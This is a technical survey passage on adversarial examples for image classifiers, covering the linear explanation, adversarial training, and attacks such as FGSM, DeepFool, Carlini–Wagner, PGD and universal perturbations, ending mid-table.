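### Wide regions and shared directions

Goodfellow and colleagues added the FGSM direction to an MNIST image of a 4 at many strengths ε, positive and negative, and plotted the maxout network's ten class scores before the softmax. The scores changed along nearly straight lines with a few bends. The network gave the right label only in a narrow interval around the original image, and on either side the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. This is evidence against adversarial examples sitting in tiny pockets, where moving a little further in the same direction would usually restore the correct label. An attacker therefore doesn't need to find a precise point, only a direction with a positive dot product with the gradient and a long enough step. The plot follows one image along one line, but it agrees with the noise tests of Tabacof and Valle.

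A linear model should also be most confident about inputs that resemble nothing it has seen, because its score keeps growing as the input moves away from the training data. The researchers tested this by giving their MNIST models 10,000 images of Gaussian noise. They counted an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above 0.5. The maxout network made errors on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%, and the linear softmax classifier made errors on 59.8%. A radial-basis-function network made no errors, since its confidence falls with distance from what it has learned.

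Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between models is more speculative. They proposed that networks trained by the methods of the time all resemble the linear classifier one would learn from the same data. That classifier has similar weights when trained on different samples of the data, so an attack aligned with those weights should work on all the networks. If the networks instead had intricate, unrelated decision boundaries, they would be unlikely to misclassify the same altered image, let alone give it the same wrong label.

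They tested the idea with adversarial examples made for a maxout network. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier both got an example wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The maxout network and the radial-basis-function network agreed in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong. If wrong labels were spread evenly over the nine other digits, agreement would be 11%. The hypothesis predicts more agreement with the softmax classifier because it is linear and the radial-basis-function network is not.

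But 54.3% is high for a model chosen because it is not linear, and that model also agreed with the softmax classifier 53.6% of the time. The researchers took this to mean that it has a strong linear component. A simpler possibility is that some digits look alike, so any classifier that misreads a 4 tends to call it a 9. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations. The researchers conceded that their hypothesis doesn't explain all the transferred mistakes. They also inferred that perturbations should carry over from one clean image to another, because direction matters more than position. They reported no test of this idea, which became the subject of the 2016 work.

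### Averaging, generative models and radial basis functions

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried several remedies based on other explanations. If adversarial examples came from quirks of individual networks, averaging many networks should cancel the quirks. They trained twelve maxout networks from different random starts and averaged them. The averaged networks misclassified 91.1% of examples designed against the whole group, and still misclassified 87.9% of those designed against a single member.

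The MP-DBM (multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine) models the distribution of the images themselves, and it misclassifies only 0.88% of clean digits. FGSM raised its error rate to 97.5%. This suggests that classifiers don't fail just because they learn to tell digits apart without learning what a digit looks like.

The radial-basis-function (RBF) network behaved differently. An RBF unit compares the image with a stored template, and its output falls rapidly as the image moves away from the template, whereas a linear unit's output would keep growing. FGSM still made the network misclassify more than half of the digits, but the network's average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. This counts as resistance if uncertain answers can be discarded, but not if the correct digit is needed. RBF units also cope badly with shifted or otherwise transformed images.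 When the researchers built deeper networks from RBF units, every network that was nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high error on its training images.

### Training on one-step examples

Deep networks differ from linear classifiers in one respect that gave Goodfellow and colleagues some hope. A network with enough hidden units can represent a function that stays constant around each training image and still gives different images different labels, which no linear function can do. Ordinary training doesn't ask for such a function. With a one-step attack, they could generate new adversarial examples at every update of the weights, and they trained on the loss

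$$\tilde J(x) = \alpha\, J(x) + (1-\alpha)\, J\big(x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g)\big)$$

with α = 0.5, so that clean and adversarial images counted equally.

Adversarial training lowered the error of a maxout network with dropout on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. The network still made mistakes on adversarial versions of its own training images, so it was enlarged from 240 to 1,600 units per layer, and training was stopped based on the error on adversarial validation images. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted and had an error of 1.14%. With it, the error averaged 0.782% over five runs. This was the best published result for methods that ignore how pixels are arranged, though it was statistically indistinguishable from the previous best of 0.79%.

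Adversarial training cut this kind of network's error on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25 from 89.4% to 17.9%, although its confidence in the remaining mistakes still averaged 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same size gave almost no protection. The error on FGSM examples was 86.2% for networks trained on digits with ±ε added at random to each pixel, and 90.4% for those trained with uniform noise. This fits the linear argument, in which random noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed direction and so rarely produces a hard example.

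Adversarial training differs from adding an ℓ1 penalty on the weights, even though ‖w‖₁ appears in the worst-case loss of logistic regression. There, ‖w‖₁ is inside ζ, so its effect fades once the model classifies an image correctly by a wide margin, while a penalty added outside the loss does not fade. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but an ℓ1 coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the maxout network with an error rate above 5% on its training images.

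FGSM examples computed on the adversarially trained network fooled it 17.9% of the time, but examples computed on the original network fooled it 19.6% of the time. This suggested a problem, because an attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one who has to use a different network. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), by Tramèr, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, found a much larger gap of this kind on ImageNet and explained it.

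A network's loss on one-step examples can fall in two ways. The network can become robust, or its loss surface can bend just around the training images, so that the gradient there points in a direction that does little harm. The second change weakens the attack without making the network more robust. Tramèr and colleagues called this a degenerate minimum, and it is a form of gradient masking.

Tramèr and colleagues examined an Inception v3 network that Alexey Kurakin and colleagues had trained on examples from a one-step attack closely related to FGSM. The one-step attack reached about 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack could reach on an ordinary Inception v3 network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The trained network's gradient had become misleading, though it had not vanished. Its average norm was 0.17, against 0.10 for the ordinary network. One-step examples made on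 the trained network fooled it 26.6% of the time, while examples made on four other networks fooled it 35% to 36% of the time. Moving the image a short random distance before computing the gradient made the one-step attack much stronger. As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues added adversarial examples from other, fixed networks to the training data, because the network in training cannot influence their gradients.

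*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) found that networks trained on FGSM examples at large ε had no robustness against projected gradient descent, a multi-step attack. At small ε, FGSM was a reasonable attack to train against, because the loss was often close enough to linear around an image that FGSM found nearly the same adversarial examples as the multi-step attack. The 17.9% on MNIST therefore measures resistance to FGSM only.

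### High dimension and tilted boundaries

The linear explanation claims that high dimension makes linear models fragile and that deep networks are close enough to linear to inherit this fragility. Tanay and Griffin disputed the first claim. The shift ε‖w‖₁ grows with the number of pixels, but the score w·x that it has to overcome grows in proportion, provided that the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. The pixel-wise change just large enough to reach the boundary, |w·x + b|/‖w‖₁, therefore stays the same size as the image gets bigger.

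To check this, they enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, added slight noise to both versions and trained a linear SVM on each. Both classifiers misclassified 2.7% of clean images. To make them misclassify 99% of the digits, they needed perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having fifty times as many dimensions did not make the classifier easier to fool.

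The objection is correct, but it doesn't affect the comparison with random noise. In this experiment the distance to the boundary grew from 4.6 to 31, while independent noise of a given strength per pixel still moves an image the same short distance in any fixed direction. High dimension explains why noise is so harmless compared with a chosen perturbation, but not why the chosen perturbation can be so small.

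Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples, which shows that linearity alone is not sufficient to produce them. Every image is 100 × 100 pixels with random noise in the left half, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learns to ignore the left half and give equal weight to every pixel in the right half. Moving an image along the gradient turns its right half grey at the decision boundary and then the colour of the other class, so a person looking at it would change their answer too.

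Tanay and Griffin proposed that a linear classifier's vulnerability to adversarial examples depends on how its boundary lies relative to the data. They compared linear classifiers with the one that assigns each image to the class whose average image is nearer, and whose weights therefore point from one class average to the other. Tilting this classifier's boundary towards a direction in which the images hardly vary moves almost no image to the other side, but it brings the boundary close to all of them. In one of their examples, the variance in the tilting direction is a millionth of the variance across the boundary. Increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels, but for a point at distance 1 from the untilted boundary, it reduces the distance to the tilted boundary from cos 9° = 0.99 to cos 81° = 0.16.

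Overfitting can produce this tilt. With strong regularisation (heavy weight decay), the SVM for 3s and 7s stayed within about 4 degrees of the nearest-average classifier, and fooling it took a visible change to the image. With weak regularisation, the angle reached about 83 degrees, the error on test images rose, and a faint, noise-like pattern was enough to fool the classifier. Such patterns resemble the ones that fool ImageNet networks, so Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of the same tilt. They admitted that nobody knew how to regularise a deep network against it. Even for linear classifiers, regularisation stopped working against the tilt once they rescaled the pixel values in a standard way before training. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) contains the related conjecture that adversarial training removes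 the tilt.

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, revisited the original logistic regression. They started the weights at the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 and trained with an ℓ2 penalty. At ε = 0.25 the FGSM error fell from 99% to 59%, while the clean error rose from 1.6% to 4%. They also disputed Goodfellow and colleagues' remark that the FGSM perturbation for this task has no recognisable connection with 3s and 7s. The two digits are visible in the unsigned gradient, but taking the sign inflates the tiny weights around the border of the image to full size. They presented the result as grounds for rejecting the linear explanation. The drop in FGSM error is large, but 59% with two classes is still worse than random guessing, so regularisation removes part of the weakness and leaves much of it.

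### How linear networks are

The second claim, that deep networks are nearly linear, can be measured directly. A network of ReLU layers divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) presented an algorithm that finds every point where a straight line passes from one region into another. They applied it to the line between an image and its FGSM example, and to a line of equal length in a random direction. The first line crossed many regions, whereas it would have stayed inside one if the linear explanation held in its strictest form. For normally trained networks, it also crossed more regions than the random line, with a median ratio of 1.36, although for about a quarter of the images the ratio was just below 1 or lower.

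The number of regions a path crosses is weak evidence by itself, because many of those regions can have almost the same slope. Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledged that the linear explanation needs only a roughly constant gradient, so they also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients further along the path. These differed by more than 250% on average. This is stronger evidence against the linear explanation, though it may overstate the case. If the difference is relative to the starting gradient, a gradient that kept its direction and grew to three and a half times its length would also differ by 250%, and FGSM would work better than the linear estimate predicts.

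Other measurements suggest that the direction changes too. On the ordinary Inception v3 network, Tramèr and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.13 between one-step and multi-step perturbations, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two random directions in so many dimensions would have a cosine similarity very close to 0, so the first gradient does carry information about where the multi-step attack will go, but not much. Mądry and colleagues found adversarial perturbations whose dot product with the gradient at the image was negative, so a perturbation can be adversarial without a positive dot product.

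Networks trained to resist attack turned out to be more linear than ordinary ones, the opposite of what the linear explanation predicts. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted up to five times fewer linear regions in them along the same paths. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) reports that adversarial training makes the loss surface smoother and less curved, so that simple attacks on a robust network do about as well as elaborate ones. The reverse happens in the degenerate case, where a network trained on one-step examples resists them by making its loss surface more curved.

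The formula ε‖g‖₁ allows for robust linear networks, because a linear function can have a gentle slope. On this reading, a network is vulnerable because its slope, summed over all the pixels, is steep compared with the margin between its top scores, not because it is "too linear". The formula does not explain why ordinary training produces such steep slopes. Boundary tilting is one proposed reason, with good evidence for linear classifiers but little so far for deep ones.

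The rest of the 2014 account has held up better. Adversarial examples fill wide regions, the advantage of a chosen direction over random noise grows with the number of pixels, and for small ε a single gradient often approximates well how the loss changes. For larger perturbations the loss is no longer close to linear, and an attacker who computes the gradient only once misses most of the possible damage.

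## 2015 to 2017: smaller and stronger perturbations for a single image

FGSM computes one gradient and takes one step of fixed size, whether the image lies close to a decision boundary or far from it. The attacks that followed improved on it in two ways, depending on what the attacker wanted. One aim is to find the smallest perturbation that changes the label. If k(x) is the label the network gives to x, the problem is

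$$\min_r \; \|r\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad k(x+r) \ne k(x) .$$

The L-BFGS attack of 2013 solved a version of this with a chosen wrong label, and DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack have the same aim. The other aim is to do the most damage within a fixed budget:

$$\max_r \; J(x+r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|r\|_\infty \le \varepsilon ,$$

where J is the loss for the correct label. FGSM is a one-step attempt at this problem, and the basic iterative method and projected gradient descent (PGD) take many steps.

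An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation gives a distance for each image, while an attack with a fixed budget ε gives an error rate at that budget. If the exact smallest distance were known for every image, the error rate at any ε would be the fraction of images whose distance is at most ε. Researchers can't compute these distances exactly for a large network, so they estimate them with attacks.

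### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, began with the one case that has an exact answer, a linear classifier with two classes. Let f(x) = w·x + b, and let the sign of f be the label. As with any flat boundary, the shortest way to it runs along w and has length |f(x)|/‖w‖₂, so the smallest perturbation that reaches it is

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w .$$

For f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 at the point (3, 4), without the usual limits on pixel values, f = 20 and ‖w‖₂² = 25. The smallest perturbation under the ℓ2 norm is therefore r = −(20/25)(3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2), which has an ℓ2 norm of 4 and moves the point to (0.6, 0.8), where f is 0. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the smallest perturbation changes every coordinate by the same amount, |f(x)|/‖w‖₁ = 20/7, or about 2.86. This is the FGSM direction with a step just long enough to reach the boundary. The largest change to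 a coordinate falls from 3.2 to 2.86, while the ℓ2 norm rises from 4 to 4.04.

For a deep network, DeepFool replaces f near the current point x_i with its linear approximation and solves

$$f(x_i) + \nabla f(x_i)\cdot r_i = 0$$

with the same formula, using the gradient in place of w. It moves to x_i + r_i, computes a new gradient there and repeats until the label changes. The perturbation is the sum of the steps. This is a form of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero.

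Suppose the boundary is curved, as with f(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1, where it is a circle of radius 1. The starting point is again (3, 4), which is 5 from the centre and therefore 4 from the boundary. Successive steps bring the point to distances of 2.6, 1.49, 1.08 and 1.003 from the centre, so it gets very close to the boundary without crossing it. The same can happen with a network, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02.

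With more than two classes, the label changes when some other class's score overtakes the score of the current label, k. DeepFool linearises the difference between the two scores for every other class j and estimates the distance to that boundary as

$$d_j = \frac{|f_j(x_i) - f_k(x_i)|}{\|\nabla f_j(x_i) - \nabla f_k(x_i)\|_2} .$$

DeepFool then steps towards the nearest boundary, which may not belong to the class with the second-highest score. For example, a class that trails by 2 points is at distance 2 if the gradients differ by a vector of length 1, while a class that trails by 3 points is at distance 1 if they differ by a vector of length 3. For a linear classifier, checking every boundary this way gives the smallest perturbation. For a deep network it may not, because DeepFool moves towards the nearest linearised boundary at each step and never revisits earlier steps.

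Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM and L-BFGS on six networks. The table gives the average size of the perturbation relative to the image, ‖r‖₂/‖x‖₂, and the time to compute one perturbation. The times were measured on a laptop for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on a graphics card for ImageNet.

| Network | Images | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
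| Fully connected | MNIST | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | – |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | – |

DeepFool found slightly smaller perturbations than L-BFGS did, and was more than 30 times as fast, usually needing fewer than three iterations. The 2016 algorithm for universal perturbations uses DeepFool as its inner step.

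The comparison with FGSM somewhat exaggerates DeepFool's advantage. The researchers used a single ε for all images, the smallest that made a network misclassify 90% of them, so many images received a larger perturbation than they needed. They also measured FGSM's perturbations by their ℓ2 norm, although FGSM is an ℓ∞ attack. When they compared ℓ∞ norms on the four smaller networks, FGSM's perturbations were two to three times as large as DeepFool's, rather than the three to five times they found with the ℓ2 norm.

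The paper's text says a perturbation 1,000 times smaller than the image is enough to fool state-of-the-art networks, but its table gives perturbations about 1/370 the size of the image for CaffeNet and 1/530 for GoogLeNet.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner showed that DeepFool's perturbations were still well above the minimum. They went back to the 2013 approach of minimising a sum of two terms, one for the size of the perturbation and one for the label, and tested which version of the label term worked best. For a target label t, their ℓ2 attack solves

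$$\min_r \; \|r\|_2^2 + c\, h(x+r), \qquad h(x') = \max\!\Big(\max_{i \ne t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where the z_i are the class scores before the softmax. With κ = 0, h is positive as long as another class outscores t, and zero once t is ahead. From then on, only the size of the perturbation matters. A larger κ makes the attack continue until t leads by that margin, which gives a more confident mistake.

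To keep the pixel values between 0 and 1, they wrote x + r = ½(tanh u + 1) and optimised u, which can take any value because tanh u always lies between −1 and 1. They searched for the smallest c that succeeded by bisection, trying 20 values and running up to 10,000 steps of Adam (a variant of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes) for each.

Carlini and Wagner tested seven label terms on MNIST. The cross-entropy loss, which Szegedy and colleagues had used, always succeeded, but its perturbations were 25% to 30% longer than those from the term above. The paper calls cross-entropy the worst of the seven, although three others in its table failed for roughly half of the randomly chosen targets. One of those three depended directly on the target's probability, which is almost zero at the original image and has a tiny gradient there, so c had to be about a million for the attack to change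 the image at all. Once the image had changed a little, the gradient grew quickly, and the label term, multiplied by the huge c, outweighed the penalty on size.

Using the scores avoids this problem because they change more evenly. Along the straight path from an image to its adversarial example, the target's score changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. This supports a modest form of the linear explanation, at least on these paths.

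On ordinary networks, DeepFool's perturbations had an average ℓ2 norm of 2.11 for MNIST, 0.85 for CIFAR-10 and 0.91 for ImageNet, compared with 1.36, 0.17 and 0.32 for Carlini and Wagner's. Carlini and Wagner got these results by attacking many target labels for each image and keeping the easiest. A norm of 0.32 is enough to change only about 6,700 of the 268,203 values in one of their photographs by one grey level each. Their ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

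Their main target was defensive distillation, a defence that had reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defender trains a network with every score divided by a temperature T, such as 100, before the softmax. A second network is then trained at the same temperature on the first network's output probabilities, and T is set back to 1 when this second network is used. Training with T = 100 makes the scores about 100 times larger, so at T = 1 the softmax gives one class a probability of almost exactly 1. The gradient becomes so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero, which leaves L-BFGS and DeepFool with no gradient to follow.

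The Carlini–Wagner attack uses the scores directly and succeeded on every image. For random targets, distillation raised the average ℓ2 norm of the perturbations from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, but they remained small. The defence had mostly disabled the attacks used to test it. Biggio and colleagues ran into the same problem in 2013, when the flat output of a sigmoid stopped their search.

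### Many small steps within a budget

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned FGSM into an attack of many steps, which they called the basic iterative method:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{N+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_N + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_N))\big\} .$$

The clipping keeps each pixel value within ε of its original value and between 0 and 255. The step size α is one grey level, and the number of steps is the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is 20 for ε = 16. If no component of the gradient changed sign between steps, the method would end at exactly the FGSM image. If a component does change sign, the method reverses that pixel's movement, which FGSM cannot do.

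They also introduced a version that targets the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. ImageNet has many similar classes, and an attack that only raises the loss may make the network confuse one breed of sled dog with another. The least-likely-class method produces mistakes such as labeling a dog as an airplane.

FGSM halved the accuracy of an Inception v3 network on 50,000 ImageNet photographs even at the smallest values of the perturbation limit ε. Raising ε hardly helped until it passed 32, where the noise begins to destroy the picture. The basic iterative method lowered accuracy more at every ε below 48. The difference is greatest when the attacker wants a particular label. Even when Carlini and Wagner let FGSM use the best ε for each image, it reached a randomly chosen label for only 42% of MNIST images, 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of ImageNet images. The basic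 iterative method succeeded for 100%, 100% and 99%, respectively.

Stronger attacks did not transfer better. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio used each of four Inception networks to perturb 1,000 photographs with ε = 16, then tested the results on the other three. The networks were two copies of Inception v3 with different starting weights, an Inception v3 with a different nonlinear function, and an Inception v4. The transfer rate is the share of images that fooled the target network among those that fooled the source network. The last row gives the target's error on all 1,000 images.

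| | FGSM | Basic iterative | Iterative, least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the source network | 62–70% | 73–79% | 99–100% |
| Transfer rate to another network | 47–59% | 30–46% | 9–15% |
| Error of another network | 45–55% | 40–51% | 27–35% |

Kurakin and colleagues concluded that one-step attacks are the best choice against a network the attacker cannot inspect. They suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the source network's weights, but did not test this.

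FGSM's advantage over the basic iterative method in transfer depends heavily on the measure. The gap in transfer rates is 10 points or more for most pairs of networks, but an attacker who submits every altered image gains only a few points by using FGSM. Part of the difference may come from the selection of images, since the iterative attack fools the source network on more of them, and its transfer rate therefore includes harder images that FGSM's rate leaves out. The errors in the last row also include photographs that the target gets wrong without any attack, about 22% for these networks. The least-likely-class method transfers poorly on either measure.

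Kurakin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the photographs to the same classifier. Many remained adversarial, although the attack was not designed to account for the camera. Wiyatno and colleagues report that images made with FGSM stayed adversarial most often, and those made with the iterative least-likely-class method least often. Printing and photographing disturb fine detail, so this result also fits the idea that iterative attacks depend on precise combinations of pixel values.

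### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues used the same kind of step and wrote it in a more general form:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^t))\big) .$$

S is the set of allowed perturbations, and Π moves any point outside x + S to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ budget, this projection is clipping, so the update is identical to that of the basic iterative method. But this version of PGD starts from a random point within the budget, and the attacker can run it several times from different starts and keep the result that is worst for the model.

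They used the restarts to study whether gradient steps reliably find the worst perturbation. A network's loss has many local maxima around an image, so an attack could easily get stuck at a poor one. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts for each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at different points, in nearly perpendicular directions from the image, but the losses there were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. An attacker therefore gains little by finding a particular maximum.

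Based on this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find perturbations that raised the loss much more than PGD's, and called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. "Universal" here refers to the whole class of first-order attacks, and PGD still computes a separate perturbation for each image. They conceded that isolated, much higher maxima of the loss could exist where gradient methods rarely find them. Repeated PGD runs cannot rule this out because they all search in the same way.

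### How weak attacks overstate robustness

A successful attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists, but a failed attack may have missed one. A weak attack therefore makes a network look more robust than it is, because it overestimates the distance to the boundary or the accuracy within the budget.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues demonstrated this by training the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more passes through the data, using only adversarial images. They trained one copy of each network on DeepFool images and another on FGSM images. Training on DeepFool images increased the average distance to the boundary, as measured by DeepFool, by about 50% on MNIST and 40% for the Network in Network model on CIFAR-10. Training on FGSM images sometimes reduced the distance. It also raised the error on clean images, from 1% to 4.4% for LeNet on MNIST and from 11.5% to 21.2% for Network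 in Network.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the FGSM perturbations were too large to train on. To test this, they multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by 2 and by 3 before training, and the resulting networks were less robust. Some of the magnified perturbations made a handwritten 1 look like a 7, so the network was learning from wrongly labelled digits. Goodfellow and colleagues had mixed clean and adversarial images throughout training, so the gains they reported for FGSM training do not contradict this result.

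They then trained Network in Network on FGSM images with a lower learning rate and measured its robustness after each pass with both DeepFool and FGSM. DeepFool showed that the network had become less robust after the first pass. Measured with FGSM, the network seemed to become more robust from the start, and its later improvement looked larger than it was.

Their own gains deserve the same caution, because they used DeepFool both to train and to test the networks. Carlini and Wagner later showed, using defensive distillation, that DeepFool can fail on a network even when adversarial examples exist close to the original images.

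Kurakin and colleagues found a more extreme case on ImageNet. A network trained on FGSM images classified 76.6% of clean photographs correctly, but 88.7% of FGSM photographs with ε = 8. They called the cause label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, and its single step leaves such a regular pattern that the network can learn to infer the label from it. The effect disappeared when they used a one-step attack that targets the least likely class and so doesn't use the correct label.

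Training on that attack gave a more believable result, but the network still failed against stronger attacks. At ε = 16, it correctly classified 73.9% of one-step adversarial images but only 23.2% of those made with the basic iterative method, slightly below the 25.9% for a network without adversarial training.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues avoided training against a weak attack by first stating what a robust network should achieve. Write θ for the network's weights and L(θ, x, y) for its loss at image x with correct label y. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the images themselves. They proposed minimising the average of the worst loss that any allowed perturbation can cause:

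$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{r \in S} L(\theta, x + r, y)\Big] .$$

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is training. Training on FGSM examples treats the loss as linear when solving the inner problem. If the true worst-case loss were small for an image, no perturbation in S could change its label, whatever attack produced it.

In each training step, PGD perturbs every image in the batch using the current weights, and the training program then updates the weights on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary ones. This update might not reduce the worst-case loss, because changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. If the loss is smooth, this effect can be ignored, because by Danskin's theorem the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation,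 with that perturbation held fixed. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because ReLU networks are not smooth and PGD only approximates the maximum, but the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

Training against PGD on CIFAR-10 took seven PGD steps for each image, so every update of the weights needed about eight times as many gradient computations as usual. The method also needs larger networks. Small networks that could learn to classify clean digits gave the same label to every image when trained against PGD, because they could not represent the more complicated boundary. Kurakin and colleagues had tried training on iterative examples for ImageNet without any benefit, and they suspected that their networks were also too small.

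With large enough networks, Mądry and colleagues obtained the following accuracies on test images. The perturbation could change each pixel value by at most ε = 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1 for MNIST, and by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
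| Strongest PGD attack tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |

The strongest attack used 100 steps and 20 restarts on MNIST, and 20 steps on CIFAR-10. These results are far better than those of earlier defences. The drop down each column again shows how much the measured accuracy depends on the attack. The results apply only to the kind of perturbation used in training, and on MNIST, accuracy fell sharply once the perturbation budget rose a little above 0.3.

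The min-max formula covers every perturbation in S, but the trained network is not guaranteed to withstand them all, because PGD finds a high loss that is not provably the highest. The 45.8% is therefore an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy, which is why Mądry and colleagues invited others to attack their networks.

### Robust accuracy since 2017

The public leaderboard RobustBench tests defended networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, so that results are comparable. AutoAttack has no settings for the tester to choose, and its attacks include versions of PGD and a search that uses no gradients. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), it is still the leaderboard's standard tool.

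In late 2020, the leaderboard listed a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues with a robust accuracy of 44.04% at 8/255, close to their own estimate. Four of the other listed networks had a robust accuracy below 2%, including two from papers accepted at leading conferences. An ordinary network classified 94.78% of clean images correctly and none of the attacked ones. The best network, which was trained on extra images, reached a robust accuracy of about 66%.

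The record has risen since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 186 RobustBench entries published up to 2024, reports a best robust accuracy of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and 62.12% on ImageNet for a budget of 4/255. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the survey therefore still misclassifies about one image in four under AutoAttack, including images it gets wrong without any perturbation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different CIFAR-10 network first but gives no score for it.

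Robust networks also make more mistakes on unaltered images. The record-holding robust network on CIFAR-10 classifies 93.6% of them correctly, while the best ordinary network reaches 99.5%. Some of this gap comes from comparing different designs. Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet network with an ordinary one of the same or the closest available design and found that the robust networks were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average.

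## 2016: one perturbation that works on most images

Every attack described so far computes a new perturbation for each image. Szegedy and colleagues had found that an altered image can also fool other networks (transfer across models), even ones trained on different images (transfer across training sets). In transfer across images, the attacker adds the perturbation computed for one image to a different image and tests it on the same network.

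Goodfellow and colleagues also expected a perturbation made for one image to work on others, but they reported no test of this. Their closest experiment was a logistic regression that separated 3s from 7s, with one perturbation for every 3 and its negative for every 7. Both are needed, because adding the perturbation for 3s to a 7 moves the 7 further from the decision boundary. With equal numbers of both digits, a single perturbation can therefore change only about half of the predicted labels.

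One perturbation can change a larger share of the labels when there are more classes. In a linear classifier with scores z_j = w_j·x + b_j, adding v to any image x changes each score by w_j·v. If v is long enough, every image gets the label of the class with the largest w_j·v, and only images that already had this label keep it. With 1,000 equally common classes, one vector could therefore change 99.9% of the labels. This argument doesn't establish how long v must be, and in a deep network the gradients also differ from image to image.

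Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, took perturbations that DeepFool and FGSM had computed for a randomly picked photograph, rescaled them and added them to the ImageNet validation images. At an ℓ2 norm of 2,000, these perturbations fooled CaffeNet on far fewer images than the 85% reached by a perturbation designed for many images, so finding one that works on most images requires a separate search. The results do not support a claim that Goodfellow made in a 2017 Stanford lecture, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*. According to a student's notes, *Lecture 16*, he said that the difference between an image and its adversarial version always produces an adversarial example when added to another clean image.

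### One vector for most images

Let k(x) be the label a network gives to image x, and μ the distribution of natural images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call v universal if it satisfies two conditions:

$$\|v\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big(k(x+v) \ne k(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

The budget ε, written ξ in the paper, limits the size of v, and p selects the norm used to measure it. The probability is the fooling rate, so when δ = 0.2, v must change at least 80% of the labels.

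The fooling rate doesn't depend on the true labels, so it also counts changes from a wrong label to the right one. Suppose a network misclassifies 30% of clean images and v has a fooling rate of 80%. The error rate under attack is at least 50%, and it is exactly 50% only if v corrects every original mistake. It will usually be higher, because the attack isn't designed to move images towards their correct labels.

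The two kinds of perturbation differ in the order of "for most images" and "there is":

| Kind | Condition |
|---|---|
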